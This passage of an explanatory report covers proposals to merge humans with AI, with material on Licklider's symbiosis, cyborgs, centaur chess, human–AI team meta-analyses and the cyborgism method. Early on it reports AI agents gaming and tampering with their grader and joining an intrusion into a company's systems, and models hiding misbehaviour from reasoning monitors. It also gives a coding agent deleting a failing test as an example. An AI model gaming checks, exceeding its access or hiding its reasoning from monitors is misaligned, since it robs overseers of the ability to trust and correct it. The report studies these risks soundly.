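# Directed co-evolution of humans and AI through cybernetic integration

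## The idea and the vocabulary it needs

Directed co-evolution of humans and AI is a family of proposals for responding to advanced AI by joining with it. Some proponents would put electrodes in the brain. Others would couple people to software so tightly that the two work as one, or imagine AI partners that pass from parent to child. They all hope that people can steer this joint development and stay in charge of it. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote of a "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960, and Elon Musk gives merging with AI as the reason for his implant company, Neuralink.

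Taken as a claim about safety, the idea rests on a short argument:

1. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, may come.
2. People may be unable to control a superintelligence from outside.
3. If people are part of the superintelligent system, no outsider remains for them to control.
4. So people should integrate with AI.

The conclusion doesn't follow yet, because premise 3 places people inside the system without giving them any say in it. The argument needs a further premise between 3 and 4, which this report calls the steering premise: once people and AI form one system, human goals continue to steer it. Each proposal from Licklider's onward needs to give a reason to believe this premise, because whether a merger would make anyone safer depends on that reason.

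Such a reason is hard to find, because the grounds for premise 2 also count against the steering premise. People might fail to control a superintelligence from outside because it would think faster than they do, foresee their checks and find ways around them. An implant doesn't by itself close that gap in ability. If the AI plans far better than the person it is joined to, the person could end up approving whatever it proposes, and might still feel that they were making up their own mind. A defender of integration has to explain why the gap closes or why it stops mattering.

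Premise 3 also has a gap, because it holds only for the people who join and the AI they join with. Somebody else may build an AI that runs alone, perhaps because it works faster without a person attached. Anyone who never joined would then be an outsider to both that AI and the merged humans.

Some evidence already supports premise 2. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, by the MIT finance researchers Lo and Zhao (2026), cites a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI that involved roughly 1,200 AI agents. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lo and Zhao also cite a 2025 experiment that penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong optimisation pressure, the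 models came to hide the misbehaviour instead of abandoning it. None of these systems was a superintelligence, so the cases show that outside control is imperfect at present levels of ability, but not that it must fail.

### Co-evolution, cybernetics and the cyborg

In biology, co-evolution means that two populations each change in response to the other, through selection, over many generations. *Coevolution*, a section of the book *Genesis* (Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie, 2024), introduces the idea with hummingbirds' beaks and the long funnels of the flowers they feed from. It then extends the term to marriages, party platforms and the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, where each side changes in response to the other but offspring do not inherit the changes.

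People describe humans and AI as co-evolving in both the loose and the literal sense. An office and a chatbot co-evolve loosely when the office reorganises its work around the chatbot and the chatbot's maker retrains it on what such offices type. The literal sense requires a population of AI systems that replicate, vary and compete, and Lo and Zhao think AI increasingly meets those conditions. Model lineages replicate through deployment and through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), vary through training, and compete for computing power, capital and attention. This requires no desire to reproduce, because versions whose behaviour gets them copied more often become more common. The literal sense is much harder to satisfy on the human side, because a human generation takes about twenty-five years and a model generation takes months. For the near future, nearly all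 the change in people will be in their habits, institutions and devices.

Co-evolution is "directed" when people choose its course through design, law and institutions instead of leaving it to competition. A small example would be a rule that allows AI systems into service only if their users can switch them off.

Cybernetics studies this kind of steering, and more broadly control and communication in animals and machines. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in his 1948 book *Cybernetics*. Its basic unit is the feedback loop, in which a device measures the state of the world, compares the measurement with a goal and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does with room temperature.

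The word "cyborg" comes from a proposal to build such loops into astronauts. In *Cyborgs and Space*, Clynes and Kline (1960) argued for altering astronauts to suit space instead of sending an earthly atmosphere with them, which would be like a fish taking a little water along to live on land. In one of their examples, a sensor reads blood pressure *y*, a controller compares it with a reference value *r* that suits the conditions in space, and the difference *r* − *y* determines how much of a drug an implanted pump releases to raise or lower the pressure. They define a cyborg as a person extended by such devices so that body and device regulate themselves together, without conscious attention. Some of the hardware already existed. Experimenters had implanted slow-release pumps under the skin of rats, and there were capsules that could deliver a hundredth of a millilitre a day for 200 days.

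Clynes and Kline wanted automation to give the astronaut more freedom. They wrote that an astronaut who had to keep adjusting machinery merely to stay alive would be its slave, whereas the cyborg would be "free to explore, to create, to think, and to feel". But they conceded that the blood-pressure loop presupposes somebody who knows the right pressure, since the loop regulates toward *r* but cannot choose it. They also recognized that a person in a psychotic episode may deny that anything is wrong and refuse medication, so they proposed that controllers on Earth or a crewmate be able to trigger the dose. The paper that introduced the cyborg thus already gave other people a way to override it. There may be good medical reasons for this, but a loop that frees its wearer from routine work can also put the wearer's body under someone else's control.

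A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. For example, a reading BCI can use electrodes to let a paralysed person move a cursor by intending to move it.

Alignment means that an AI system pursues what the people responsible for it intend. A coding agent asked to repair a fault is not aligned if it instead deletes the test that exposed the fault. Lo and Zhao use the word more narrowly, for an AI that serves humans in a way that reduces its own replication. An AI could fit their definition and still do something its operators never intended.

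A system that outdid the best mathematicians, lawyers and generals at their own work would be a candidate for superintelligence, but a program that only plays chess doesn't qualify, however well it plays. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, equates superintelligence with artificial general intelligence (AGI), though other writers often use AGI to mean AI at roughly human level. The difference matters to the argument because people might manage to control a human-level system and still lose control of a superintelligent one.

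### Changing people or changing machines

A brain-computer interface (BCI) could affect AI safety by enhancing people, merging them with AI, or helping to align AI. Enhancement improves a person's abilities, for example by adding a sense or supporting memory, so that people cope better with AI that remains separate from them. A merge makes the person and the AI parts of one system. To help with alignment, a BCI records brain activity while people answer questions or judge an AI's work. Developers then train the AI on the recordings, hoping it will learn more about human thought and values than typed words convey.

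Only the merge relies on premise 3. Enhancement leaves the outsider in place and relies on people becoming more capable, while the alignment aid relies on the outsider behaving better. Enhancement and merging need devices that both read from and write to the brain, and probably breakthroughs in surgery and implant materials. Collecting training data for the alignment aid requires only reading. Sensors outside the skull might be enough for that, although they cannot pick out individual neurons and nobody has settled how detailed the recordings must be. So a headset that yields useful training data would be poor evidence that a merge is near, and a successful implant for moving a cursor is little evidence of whether brain recordings improve alignment.

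Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie describe a broader choice behind these uses, between changing humans to suit AI and changing AI to suit humans. Until now people have fitted their tools to their bodies and minds. If the tools begin to outpace their makers, some may want to engineer people to suit the tools instead. Implants might be only an intermediate phase, and the three writers imagine a society that designs a hereditary genetic line for collaboration with AI. That goes well beyond Clynes and Kline, who also favoured "adapting man to his environment, rather than vice versa" but wanted to do it without altering heredity.

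The three authors list four possible benefits of tighter links between humans and AI. People could communicate with machines more easily, challenge them on their own terms, make sure that what AI learns reaches humans, and convince AI that humans are worth having as equal partners. The last benefit is odd for a plan to keep people in charge, because it lets AI judge whether people deserve to be equal partners.

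The paper weighs this against several dangers. The most serious for a safety strategy is that people who become closely entwined with AI, physically and mentally, might be unable to challenge it or separate from it. They might not notice that they had merged with it, and ordinary people might not notice if someone with machine-like abilities had a defect or had changed sides. Genetic redesign could also split humanity into several lines with very unequal power. People would be reducing the risks of one technology by raising those of another. The paper concludes that evolving humans to suit AI "cannot be our current preference" and that people should try to make AI more like themselves while they still can. It leaves the question open, however, because people who decline new capacities might be at a disadvantage beside the AI they built.

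They also do not claim that changing the machines is a solved problem. The Washington Times (2024), which reported from an advance copy, quotes their warning that in the long run "we cannot count on tactical human control", and that relying on machines to tame themselves would be no safer. According to the same report, they believe no single culture should dictate the machines' morality, so AI would have to learn different rules for different countries and, ideally, for different users. Making AI "more like us" therefore leaves open which people it should resemble.

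A *Book review* of *Genesis* on the forum LessWrong raises a different objection, that the book's cautious optimism about BCIs suggests either an overestimate of the interfaces or an underestimate of the pace of AI. The section on co-evolution is less optimistic than the review implies, but the point about pace counts against any merge. If superintelligence comes first, premise 3 is of no use because the outsider already exists.

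### Butler's conjecture and the three questions

Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, suggested in 1863 that people might be safe without merging with machines, so long as machines needed them. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published that June in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*, he wrote that humans are creating their own successors. He argued that machines evolve through their usefulness to people, as plants and animals evolve through natural selection, and that people will eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. But he thought it "reasonable to suppose that the machines will treat us kindly", because they will depend on people to breed, feed and mend them and to dispose of their dead. They will therefore have as much reason to look after people as a farmer has to look after livestock.

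Butler thought machines would depend completely on people only until they could reproduce, and he expected people to work towards that day out of self-interest. His letter calls for "war to the death" against every machine and adds that if people find such a war impossible, their servitude has already begun. The tone is satirical, and the letter shouldn't be read as a programme. But anyone who quotes only the sentence about kindness passes on Butler's reason, the machines' dependence on people, without his warning that this dependence may end. Lo and Zhao use that sentence as their epigraph and test the conjecture with a population model.

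The comparison with horses also shows that kind treatment doesn't guarantee control or security. A well-kept horse can balk, but it doesn't decide where the cart goes and can't quit the work. When tractors and lorries took over that work, farmers bred far fewer horses. Anyone who proposes to keep humans central in a joint future with AI therefore has to answer three questions: who sets the goals, what people can still refuse or undo, and what protects people once the AI no longer needs them.

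Good answers to any two of these questions don't guarantee a good answer to the third. If a person chooses the goals of an implanted system but can never revise them or remove the device, the person must live with an early mistake, such as a wrong reference value in the blood-pressure loop, for life. If people can refuse any option but the AI or its owner draws up all the options, they have a veto but no part in deciding what to aim for. Guaranteeing people safety and comfort without letting them choose goals or refuse would reproduce the "domestication" that Butler described.

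Protection after AI stops depending on people is the hardest of the three to check in advance. AI now relies on people for chips, electricity and repairs. Even if a proposal lets people set AI's goals and switch it off today, that doesn't show whether they would keep this control once AI could supply those things itself.

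## Licklider's man-computer symbiosis and the record of human–AI teams

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, expected people to set the goals of their partnership with computers, "at least in the early years". He had divided the work according to what people and machines each did better in 1960, and he knew that the machines would improve. Chess players and experimenters have since tried such partnerships with improving machines, so there is now some evidence about how people's share of the work changes.

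### A log of one man's working hours

Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it means two unlike organisms living in close union. His example was the fig tree, which cannot reproduce without the insect that pollinates it, while the insect's larva feeds inside the tree. He hoped to couple brains and computers about as tightly. He distinguished this partnership from tools that merely extend a person's arm or eye, and from systems that engineers had tried and failed to automate completely. The people left in those half-automated systems did the jobs the engineers could not hand to a machine, and he thought they were there "more to help than to be helped".

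Licklider's case for symbiosis began with his own working day. He could find no time-and-motion study of mental work, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to keep track of what he did during his working hours. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He spent hours plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them, but saw the relations as soon as the graphs were finished. At one point he wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against noise. Each experimenter had defined the speech-to-noise ratio differently, so he spent several hours making the data comparable, and then needed only a few seconds to learn what he wanted to know. He was also embarrassed to find that he chose problems largely by whether the clerical work was manageable.

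Licklider admitted that his log was thin evidence, since he was both its only subject and its observer. He used it only to argue that machines could do most of these clerical operations better than people, but that nobody could write the whole program in advance. Each step depended on the result of the last, so the order of operations was unforeseeable. The person and the computer would have to work through the problem together while it was still taking shape. Computing in 1960 didn't allow for that. Licklider described a commander who formulates a problem one day, spends the next with a programmer, and receives a 20-foot printout the following week, after the battle has ended.

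In Licklider's division of labour, people would set goals, form hypotheses, ask questions, define the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle very improbable situations, which matter because there are so many that their probabilities add up. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, run simulations, plot graphs and do the other routine work between decisions. It might also recognise patterns and suggest diagnoses where it could, but with "a clearly secondary status in those areas".

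Licklider listed five technical obstacles:

- A computer of the day was too fast and too expensive to wait for one person's thoughts, so many users would have to share it. He imagined "thinking centers" within 10 or 15 years, joined to one another and to their users by communication lines.
- Storing much of the technical literature would take billions of bits and, at the prices of the time, billions of dollars. He proposed to store the quantitative parts and the references and to leave the rest in books.
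- The computer would have to find items by name or by pattern, and much faster than by going through them in order. He liked a scheme called trie memory, which stores a word letter by letter along a branching path, so that words with the same beginning share the first stretch of the path.
- People and computers lacked a common language. We tell other people what to achieve, but a programmer had to tell a computer each step.
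- Most computers offered nothing better than an electric typewriter for a quick exchange with their users. He wanted a surface on which the person and the machine could both write and draw, wall displays for teams, and speech recognition with a vocabulary of about 2,000 words.

Engineers have since overcome all of these. The language problem, which Licklider thought might be the most serious, fits oddly with his scheme because solving it takes work away from the human partner. A computer that can work out how to reach a goal doesn't need a person to guide it through the steps, and people now give language models goals in plain English.

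Licklider didn't expect the partnership to last forever. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain in most of the functions that people then considered their own, and he conceded the distant future to "machines alone". Before then, he expected a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider estimated that this left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

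Licklider expected people to set the goals for as long as the symbiosis lasted. They could also refuse what the computer proposed, because evaluating its proposals was their job. He doesn't say what would protect people afterward. In fairness, he was writing a research agenda for computer engineers, and he conceded that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future partly to avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence. But because he expected the symbiosis to be temporary, he is a poor source to cite in support of a lasting union with AI.

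### Engelbart's laboratory

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, started from the person instead of the division of labour between people and computers. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report for the US Air Force's research office, set out a framework for improving people's ability to deal with hard problems. A shorter version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), defines augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex situation, understand it as far as they need to and derive solutions.

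Engelbart examined how people reach their present level of effectiveness and then looked for what could be better. He noted that people act on the world only through limited motor channels, using information that came in through limited senses. Neuralink would later make this its starting point, but Engelbart didn't treat these limits as the main thing to fix. Language, tools, methods of working and training already let people do far more with their hands and eyes than they could unaided. He regarded all of these and the person as one system, so a new tool might do little until people changed their methods and learned to use it.

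Engelbart's laboratory built a computer system that let people write, link and rearrange text on a screen. It also built the mouse, and a small keyset that the user played with the other hand, like chords on a piano. The keyset never became as popular as the mouse, according to the notes to *Douglas Carl Engelbart Developing the Underlying Concepts for Contemporary Computing*. The Doug Engelbart Institute traces the work from an idea he had in 1951, of people exploring a vast information space through display terminals, to a 90-minute public demonstration in 1968. Computer scientists still call that demonstration "the mother of all demos".

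Engelbart's machines stored, linked and displayed information, while people made the judgments. His success is therefore weak evidence about partnerships in which the machine makes better judgments than the person. Chess provides the longest public record of such partnerships.

### Centaur chess

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year Kasparov introduced a form of the game in which each player could consult a chess engine, a program that searches possible continuations and scores the resulting positions. He and Veselin Topalov played the first such match in León, Spain, in June 1998, and drew it 3–3. Kasparov wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the aim was "to create the highest level of chess ever played". The human was to supply the strategy while the engine calculated and caught blunders, a division of labour close to Licklider's.

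The freestyle tournaments that followed were open to people, engines and teams of both, which people came to call "centaurs". The largest were eight online events between 2005 and 2008. Two amateurs from New Hampshire won the first. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their US ratings as 1685 and 1398, while some of the grandmasters they faced had strong computers and ratings about 1,000 points higher. The pair used three ordinary computers and four commercial engines. They finished ahead of the entries that used Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine, and won the final 2.5–1.5 against a young Russian grandmaster and his equally well-equipped partner. People suspected that Kasparov had been helping them, which he denied.

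Kasparov attributed the win to how the amateurs handled their engines. In a passage that appears in Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*, he wrote that weak players with machines and a better process had beaten strong computers and, more remarkably, strong players with machines and a worse process. This is Engelbart's point about methods, and the most encouraging result in the record for people who hope to stay useful. The amateurs' chess judgement was far below their engines', yet they got more out of those engines than grandmasters did.

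The size of the centaurs' lead over engines in those years is less certain than the story suggests. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, write that a centaur team consistently took first place in the eight events. That claim looks too strong, because Zorchamp, an entry that ran on Hydra, won the second event. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a statistical study, used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to compare the quality of moves in 850 performances from the freestyle events and 849 by engines alone in the same years. Ranked by the share of moves that matched Stockfish's choice, freestyle entries took 8 of the top 10 places and 85 of the top 100, where equal groups would each have taken about half. On the average size of their errors, though, they did slightly worse than the engines.

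I trust the second measure somewhat more for judging strength, since a player can differ from Stockfish without playing worse when two moves are about equally good. Either way, the centaurs were at least close to the best engines of the day, and they were a little ahead in tournament results.

The centaurs' lead didn't last, though it's unclear exactly when it ended. In 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others already saw little advantage in a centaur over an engine alone. The next year a team called Intagrand won a 30-player freestyle tournament with 20.5 points from 29 games, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*. But entrants could decide each round whether to enter moves themselves or let an engine play, so the result isn't clear evidence that centaurs were stronger than engines. In a 2017 tournament an engine finished first and the best centaur came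 third.

By then engines had become so strong that a person gained nothing by choosing between them when they disagreed, which had been a large part of the centaur's job. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that choosing between engines became worthwhile again because newer ones work on quite different principles from one another, but a program now makes the choice.

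Correspondence chess, where players may think for days over a move and use engines freely, shows a similar decline. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* describes a North American event that its author won in 1996 with nine more wins than losses, when the available engines were too weak to matter much. A post in Lichess' *ELO rating* thread counts 126 draws and no decisive games in the world championship that began in 2022, and one decisive game among 137 in a 2024 qualifying event, lost through a blunder that wasn't among the engine's top five moves. These counts are unofficial, but they fit the explanation in The Spectator Australia that games between stronger players produce fewer mistakes and so fewer wins. The results suggest that hardly anyone adds enough to win, but with nearly every game drawn, they can't show whether the humans add a little or nothing.

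*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, describes this history as a moving boundary between tasks where a person improves on the machine and tasks where the machine does at least as well alone. It cites tournament evidence from Krakowski and colleagues (2023) that once players used strong engines, ordinary chess ability predicted results less well, and skill at selecting and tuning engines mattered more. People moved from choosing moves to managing engines, and the 2024 report suggests that programs have since taken over part of that work too.

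### Better than a person, worse than the machine

Chess is only one game, and experimenters have tried human–AI teams on many other tasks. Their results are easy to misread unless one separates two comparisons. Let *P(H)* be the performance of the human alone, *P(A)* that of the AI alone and *P(H+A)* that of the team. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* defines them as follows:

- augmentation = *P(H+A)* − *P(H)*
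- synergy = *P(H+A)* − max{*P(H)*, *P(A)*}

Augmentation is positive if the AI helps the person. Synergy is positive only if the team also beats the AI working alone. If a program that scores 90 per cent helps a doctor go from 70 to 80 per cent accuracy, augmentation is ten points, but the program alone would have made better diagnoses.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two as a team. The paper reports differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, so that 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. On average, teams outperformed people working alone by 0.64 but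 fell short of the better partner working alone by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

Teams did worse than the better partner when people had to decide between fixed options, with an estimated effect of −0.27. The estimate was +0.19 when they had to create something, such as a text or an image, but it rests on only 34 effect sizes and isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

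The finding most relevant to the merge is that the team's results depended on which partner was stronger alone. When the human was better than the AI, the team beat both, with an effect size of +0.46. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone, with an effect size of −0.54. In one experiment in the sample, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews got 55 per cent right alone, the AI got 73 and the team got 69. In the same set-up, with an AI that was also 73 per cent accurate, people classifying pictures of birds got 81 per cent right alone and 90 with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI over themselves.

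A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Take a yes-or-no task such as the hotel reviews, and suppose that the person accepts the AI's answer except in a fraction *d* of cases, where they override it. If a fraction *q* of those overrides are right, then

team accuracy = AI accuracy + *d*(2*q* − 1)

because each correct override repairs an error and each mistaken one creates an error. The person helps only if more than half of their overrides are right. The hotel result would come about if, for example, people overrode the AI in 20 cases out of 100 and were right in eight of them. A correct override also requires the AI to have been wrong. If the AI is right 99 times in 100, then even a perfect judge can add only one point of accuracy, while a careless one can still lose many.

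Shoresh and Loewenstein tested this problem of knowing whom to trust in simulated chess teams. Each team paired Maia, a program trained to imitate human players rated about 1900, with the engine Leela, and a "manager" program chose between their moves when they disagreed. Maia alone scored 0.40 against the opposing engine, where 1 would mean winning every game. Pairing it with a version of Leela of nearly equal strength, with a strong engine as manager, raised the score to about 0.50. Searching more deeply barely helped this manager, although the same engine would have scored 0.94 choosing its own moves. A manager that had learned only from the results of games, without seeing the proposed moves, scored 0.54, so knowing the partners' strengths helped more than knowing chess.

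They then paired Maia with successively stronger versions of Leela. Synergy shrank, and in the more unequal teams neither manager achieved any. An "oracle" manager, which could simulate how the game would continue against that particular opponent, could still gain a good deal in those teams. The weaker player was therefore still finding good moves that the stronger one missed, but no realistic manager could pick them out. The simulation shows that a partner may have something to contribute and still make the team no better, though it involved no people, and a real person can learn and talk in ways that Maia can't.

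In more than 95 per cent of the human–AI systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. The poor results therefore count mainly against that arrangement, which is a problem for plans to keep people in control by giving them the final say on every decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to each partner in advance, as Licklider had proposed, and their average of +0.22 is too uncertain to show a gain.

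Most of those experiments also predate today's AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI alone, covering 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers as of October 2026, almost all of them new. Teams again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of the better partner, by 0.35. The intervals around the old and new shortfalls overlap, so this doesn't show that teams have got worse. The new shortfall also drops to 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. Teams did better where the partners divided the work, which is some support for Licklider's approach, but the experiments differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish a cause.

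The pattern therefore holds for generative AI in general, but it is harder to say whether it holds for the strongest models of 2026. Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to appear, and their averages combine models of different ages. The figure for synergy also rests on just 54 experiments, because most researchers never measured the AI by itself. AI agents searched for and read the papers and extracted the data, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. If the 2024 split by strength still applies, better models should make synergy harder to reach on decision tasks, but this prediction has not yet been confirmed.

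### The human as bottleneck

These results support an objection to every proposal that relies on a lasting partnership. Once the AI is better at a task, a person who reviews its work has few errors left to catch and many chances to introduce new ones. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* calls human intervention at this point an "asymmetric error channel". Human review is also slow. If two insurers use the same AI to set prices, but one has an employee approve every quote without improving accuracy, that insurer pays an extra salary and its customers wait longer. Its rival can undercut it, so it will eventually drop the approval step or lose the business. The people who remain will do the jobs that nobody has managed to automate, an arrangement that Licklider described in 1960 and did not consider symbiosis.

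The experiments support the first half of this objection much better than the second. They measure how well teams perform, not whether competition then removes the person. Freestyle chess comes closest to testing this, since entrants could drop the human and engines eventually finished ahead. But ordinary chess tournaments ban engines, and people still play, though a chess engine on any phone could beat them. Rules can evidently keep a place for people who are no longer the best at something. It helps that chess players want this rule and can leave a tournament that doesn't enforce it. Companies with foreign rivals, and armies, have no organiser who can ban the faster option for everyone.

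Defenders of the partnership can argue that skill is not the only reason to include a person. Vaccaro and colleagues note that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation, and that an AI may not share human values. In such cases the fair comparison is with a person working alone, and by that standard the teams did well. In the chess review, people also keep a role in setting objectives and in governance after they have stopped being useful for choosing individual moves.

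This reply is strong when applied to goals. Accuracy is measured against a task, and every experiment in the meta-analyses used a task that was already set. The rules of freestyle chess likewise define winning, so the human-computer teams never had to choose what to aim for. This evidence therefore cannot show that people are dispensable in choosing goals. Setting a goal also takes much less time than approving each step towards it. The insurer could let the AI quote on its own and still decide which customers it wants to serve and what it will never charge them, and it would lose little speed against its rival.

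But people often discover what they want only as they go along. Licklider wanted the computer involved early for this reason, since some problems can't be properly stated until somebody has tried to solve them. A person who states a goal once and leaves the AI to pursue it may never see the intermediate results that would have changed their mind. If they stay close enough to see those results, some of the delay returns. Designing a system that lets people revise its goals without approving its every move is a problem for control engineering, and how far this reply holds depends on how well that problem can be solved.

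Responsibility is a weaker reason to keep someone in the loop. A person who must answer for a decision has a motive to check it, but if the AI judges better than they do, their corrections may lower its accuracy, as with the hotel reviews. If they approve everything instead, they take the blame for decisions they didn't really make. It makes more sense to hold people responsible for choices they can still judge, such as whether to use the system for this purpose and when to shut it down.

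## Cyborgism, or steering language models by hand

A person who only approves an AI's finished work has little to add once the AI is better at the task. *Cyborgism* (2023), by Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher janus, proposes involving the person much earlier. A language model writes a paragraph or so at a time, and the person chooses which version to keep, corrects it and decides where the text goes next. Kees and janus hoped that alignment researchers who worked this way would make faster progress than the people building more powerful AI.

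The post responded to OpenAI's plan for alignment research, under which language models would do more and more of the work and people would mostly oversee them. Kees and janus thought such a plan would bring about dangerous autonomous AI sooner. They expected autonomous AI to take control of the future unless people coordinated to prevent it, and they wanted to get as much useful thinking as possible out of language models before that happened.

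Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture coined the word "cyborgism". The method needs only a screen and a keyboard, although the name suggests implants. The devices in Clynes and Kline's cyborg were supposed to work without conscious attention, but in cyborgism a person consciously steers the language model.

### Why a text predictor seemed safer than an agent

Developers first train a language model to estimate, from the text so far, how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. Researchers call a model at this stage a base model. To generate text, the software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Given an exam question, a base model may answer it or write another question, because both are plausible continuations.

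Companies usually train base models further to turn them into assistants such as ChatGPT, partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Kees and janus wanted to keep the base model as it was because they thought the extra training narrowed what a model could write and made it more goal-directed.

Janus had already argued in 2022 that base models are "simulators". Scott Alexander's essay *Janus Simulators* compares this idea with three older ideas of AI: an agent pursues a built-in goal, a genie carries out an order and waits for the next, and an oracle answers a question and waits for the next. Janus thought that GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, was none of these. It could continue a villain's speech or a tax form equally well, and neither text was evidence of the model's own goals, if it had any.

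GPT was a poor agent because it didn't pursue goals reliably, stay coherent over long documents, track its real situation well or behave predictably. Developers saw these as faults to fix, but Kees and janus called the abilities GPT lacked the "missing pieces" of a dangerous agent. Improving the model to supply those pieces would bring such an agent closer. If a person supplied them instead, the two could do useful work together without any change to the model. Building a genie or an oracle would not avoid the problem, because a good one needs most of the same pieces.

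Kees and janus also worried that an agent's preferences are hidden inside a neural network and can influence its work at many points without anyone noticing. They argued that a base model would never choose a less accurate next word to bring about a particular ending. If so, only the person's preferences would direct the work.

The characters in the text are a problem for this argument. An accurate predictor asked to continue a story about a manipulative adviser should write manipulative advice, and the reader receives that advice whether or not the model has any aims. As long as a person reads the text before anything is done with it, the text can do little except persuade. Part of the safety therefore comes from having a person read the output, and that part would be lost if the output operated other software directly.

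### A working session

Janus began using GPT-3 in 2020 through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game. The model's first attempt at a passage was usually far worse than the best of several, but each retry took 15 seconds and the game couldn't store alternatives. Janus saved them in linked documents, then wrote a program that displayed up to a dozen at once, and eventually built a dedicated tool.

The method that came out of this is easiest to follow with an invented example. Suppose a researcher is looking for weaknesses in a plan to train AI on human approval:

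1. She writes an opening. Instead of asking the model a question, she starts a document in which the answer would naturally occur, such as a forum thread where two specialists pick the plan apart.
2. The model generates several continuations. Janus often used fewer than five, but sometimes 100 or more.
3. She reads them side by side. One has drifted into gossip about the specialists and another repeats the opening. A third points out that people may approve of a wrong answer if it sounds confident.
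4. She keeps the third, deletes a closing sentence that promises an easy fix, types "But that only works if" and generates again.
5. When the thread goes stale a few paragraphs later, she goes back to an earlier point and tries a continuation she had passed over. The abandoned branch stays saved.

Janus usually let the model write no more than a paragraph before making the next choice, and typed very little, often only half a sentence or a single word. The largest tree of text janus made this way had about 10,000 pages, with about 300 on its longest branch. The model wrote most of the words, while janus decided what the text was for and kept it coherent.

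They valued a model with erratic output because it needed to produce only one good idea in many attempts. If each continuation has a 5 per cent chance of containing an idea worth keeping, the chance that at least one of *N* independent continuations contains one is 1 − 0.95^*N*. That is 23 per cent for five continuations and over 99 per cent for 100. The average quality hardly matters if the person can recognise the best continuation, a task the "managers" in the simulated chess teams struggled with once one partner was much stronger than the other.

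Choosing among continuations also gives less control than it may seem to. Picking one of *N* equally likely continuations supplies log₂ *N* bits of information, which is 2.3 bits for five continuations and 6.6 bits for 100. Reading twenty times as much text therefore gives less than three times as much control at each step. English carries very roughly one bit per letter, so a paragraph of 500 letters holds about 500 bits, nearly all of which come from the model. Janus noticed a similar limit in practice, finding that they could control any feature of the text, but only so many at once. A person who wants more control can type more of the text themselves.

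### Loom and Pantheon

Loom is the tool that janus built. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators* describes how the user sets the number and length of the continuations the model writes, then sifts through them. Loom stores everything as a tree, so the user can jump to any earlier point and generate from there. It can also colour each token by the probability the model assigned it. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) had described an early interface of this kind for writing branching fiction. Kees and janus wanted alignment researchers to practise with such tools until they had a feel for how the model would respond.

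*Pantheon Interface* (Kees and Vanhanen, 2024) introduced Pantheon, which reverses the roles of user and AI. The user types thoughts one at a time, and AI characters called daemons respond with questions and comments meant to make the user think of something new. Each daemon is a short series of instructions to a chat model. The model typically starts by writing a long list of possible comments, then narrows it in later steps to the one the user sees. Users can rewrite the daemons, switch them off and inspect how they arrived at a comment.

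Pantheon departs from the 2023 proposal in two ways. First, Kees and Vanhanen had meant to rely on base models, but their base-model characters produced nonsense when given a real user's text, which was very different from the text in their prompts. They ended up using chat models for the daemons, the kind of model *Cyborgism* had proposed avoiding. Second, Loom shows the person every candidate, whereas a Pantheon daemon discards most of them first. One user who looked through the discarded questions thought many were better than the ones the daemons had chosen. The developers had noticed this too. They had instructed the daemons to favour surprising comments because otherwise the same stock responses kept recurring.

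Kees and janus also sketched a longer-term path, which they labelled extremely speculative. Models could adapt to individual users, people could share these personal models, and recordings of brain activity could give the model a richer signal than typing. The language model would eventually be something like an extra piece of the user's brain, much as in proposals for merging humans with AI.

### What Kees and janus thought could go wrong

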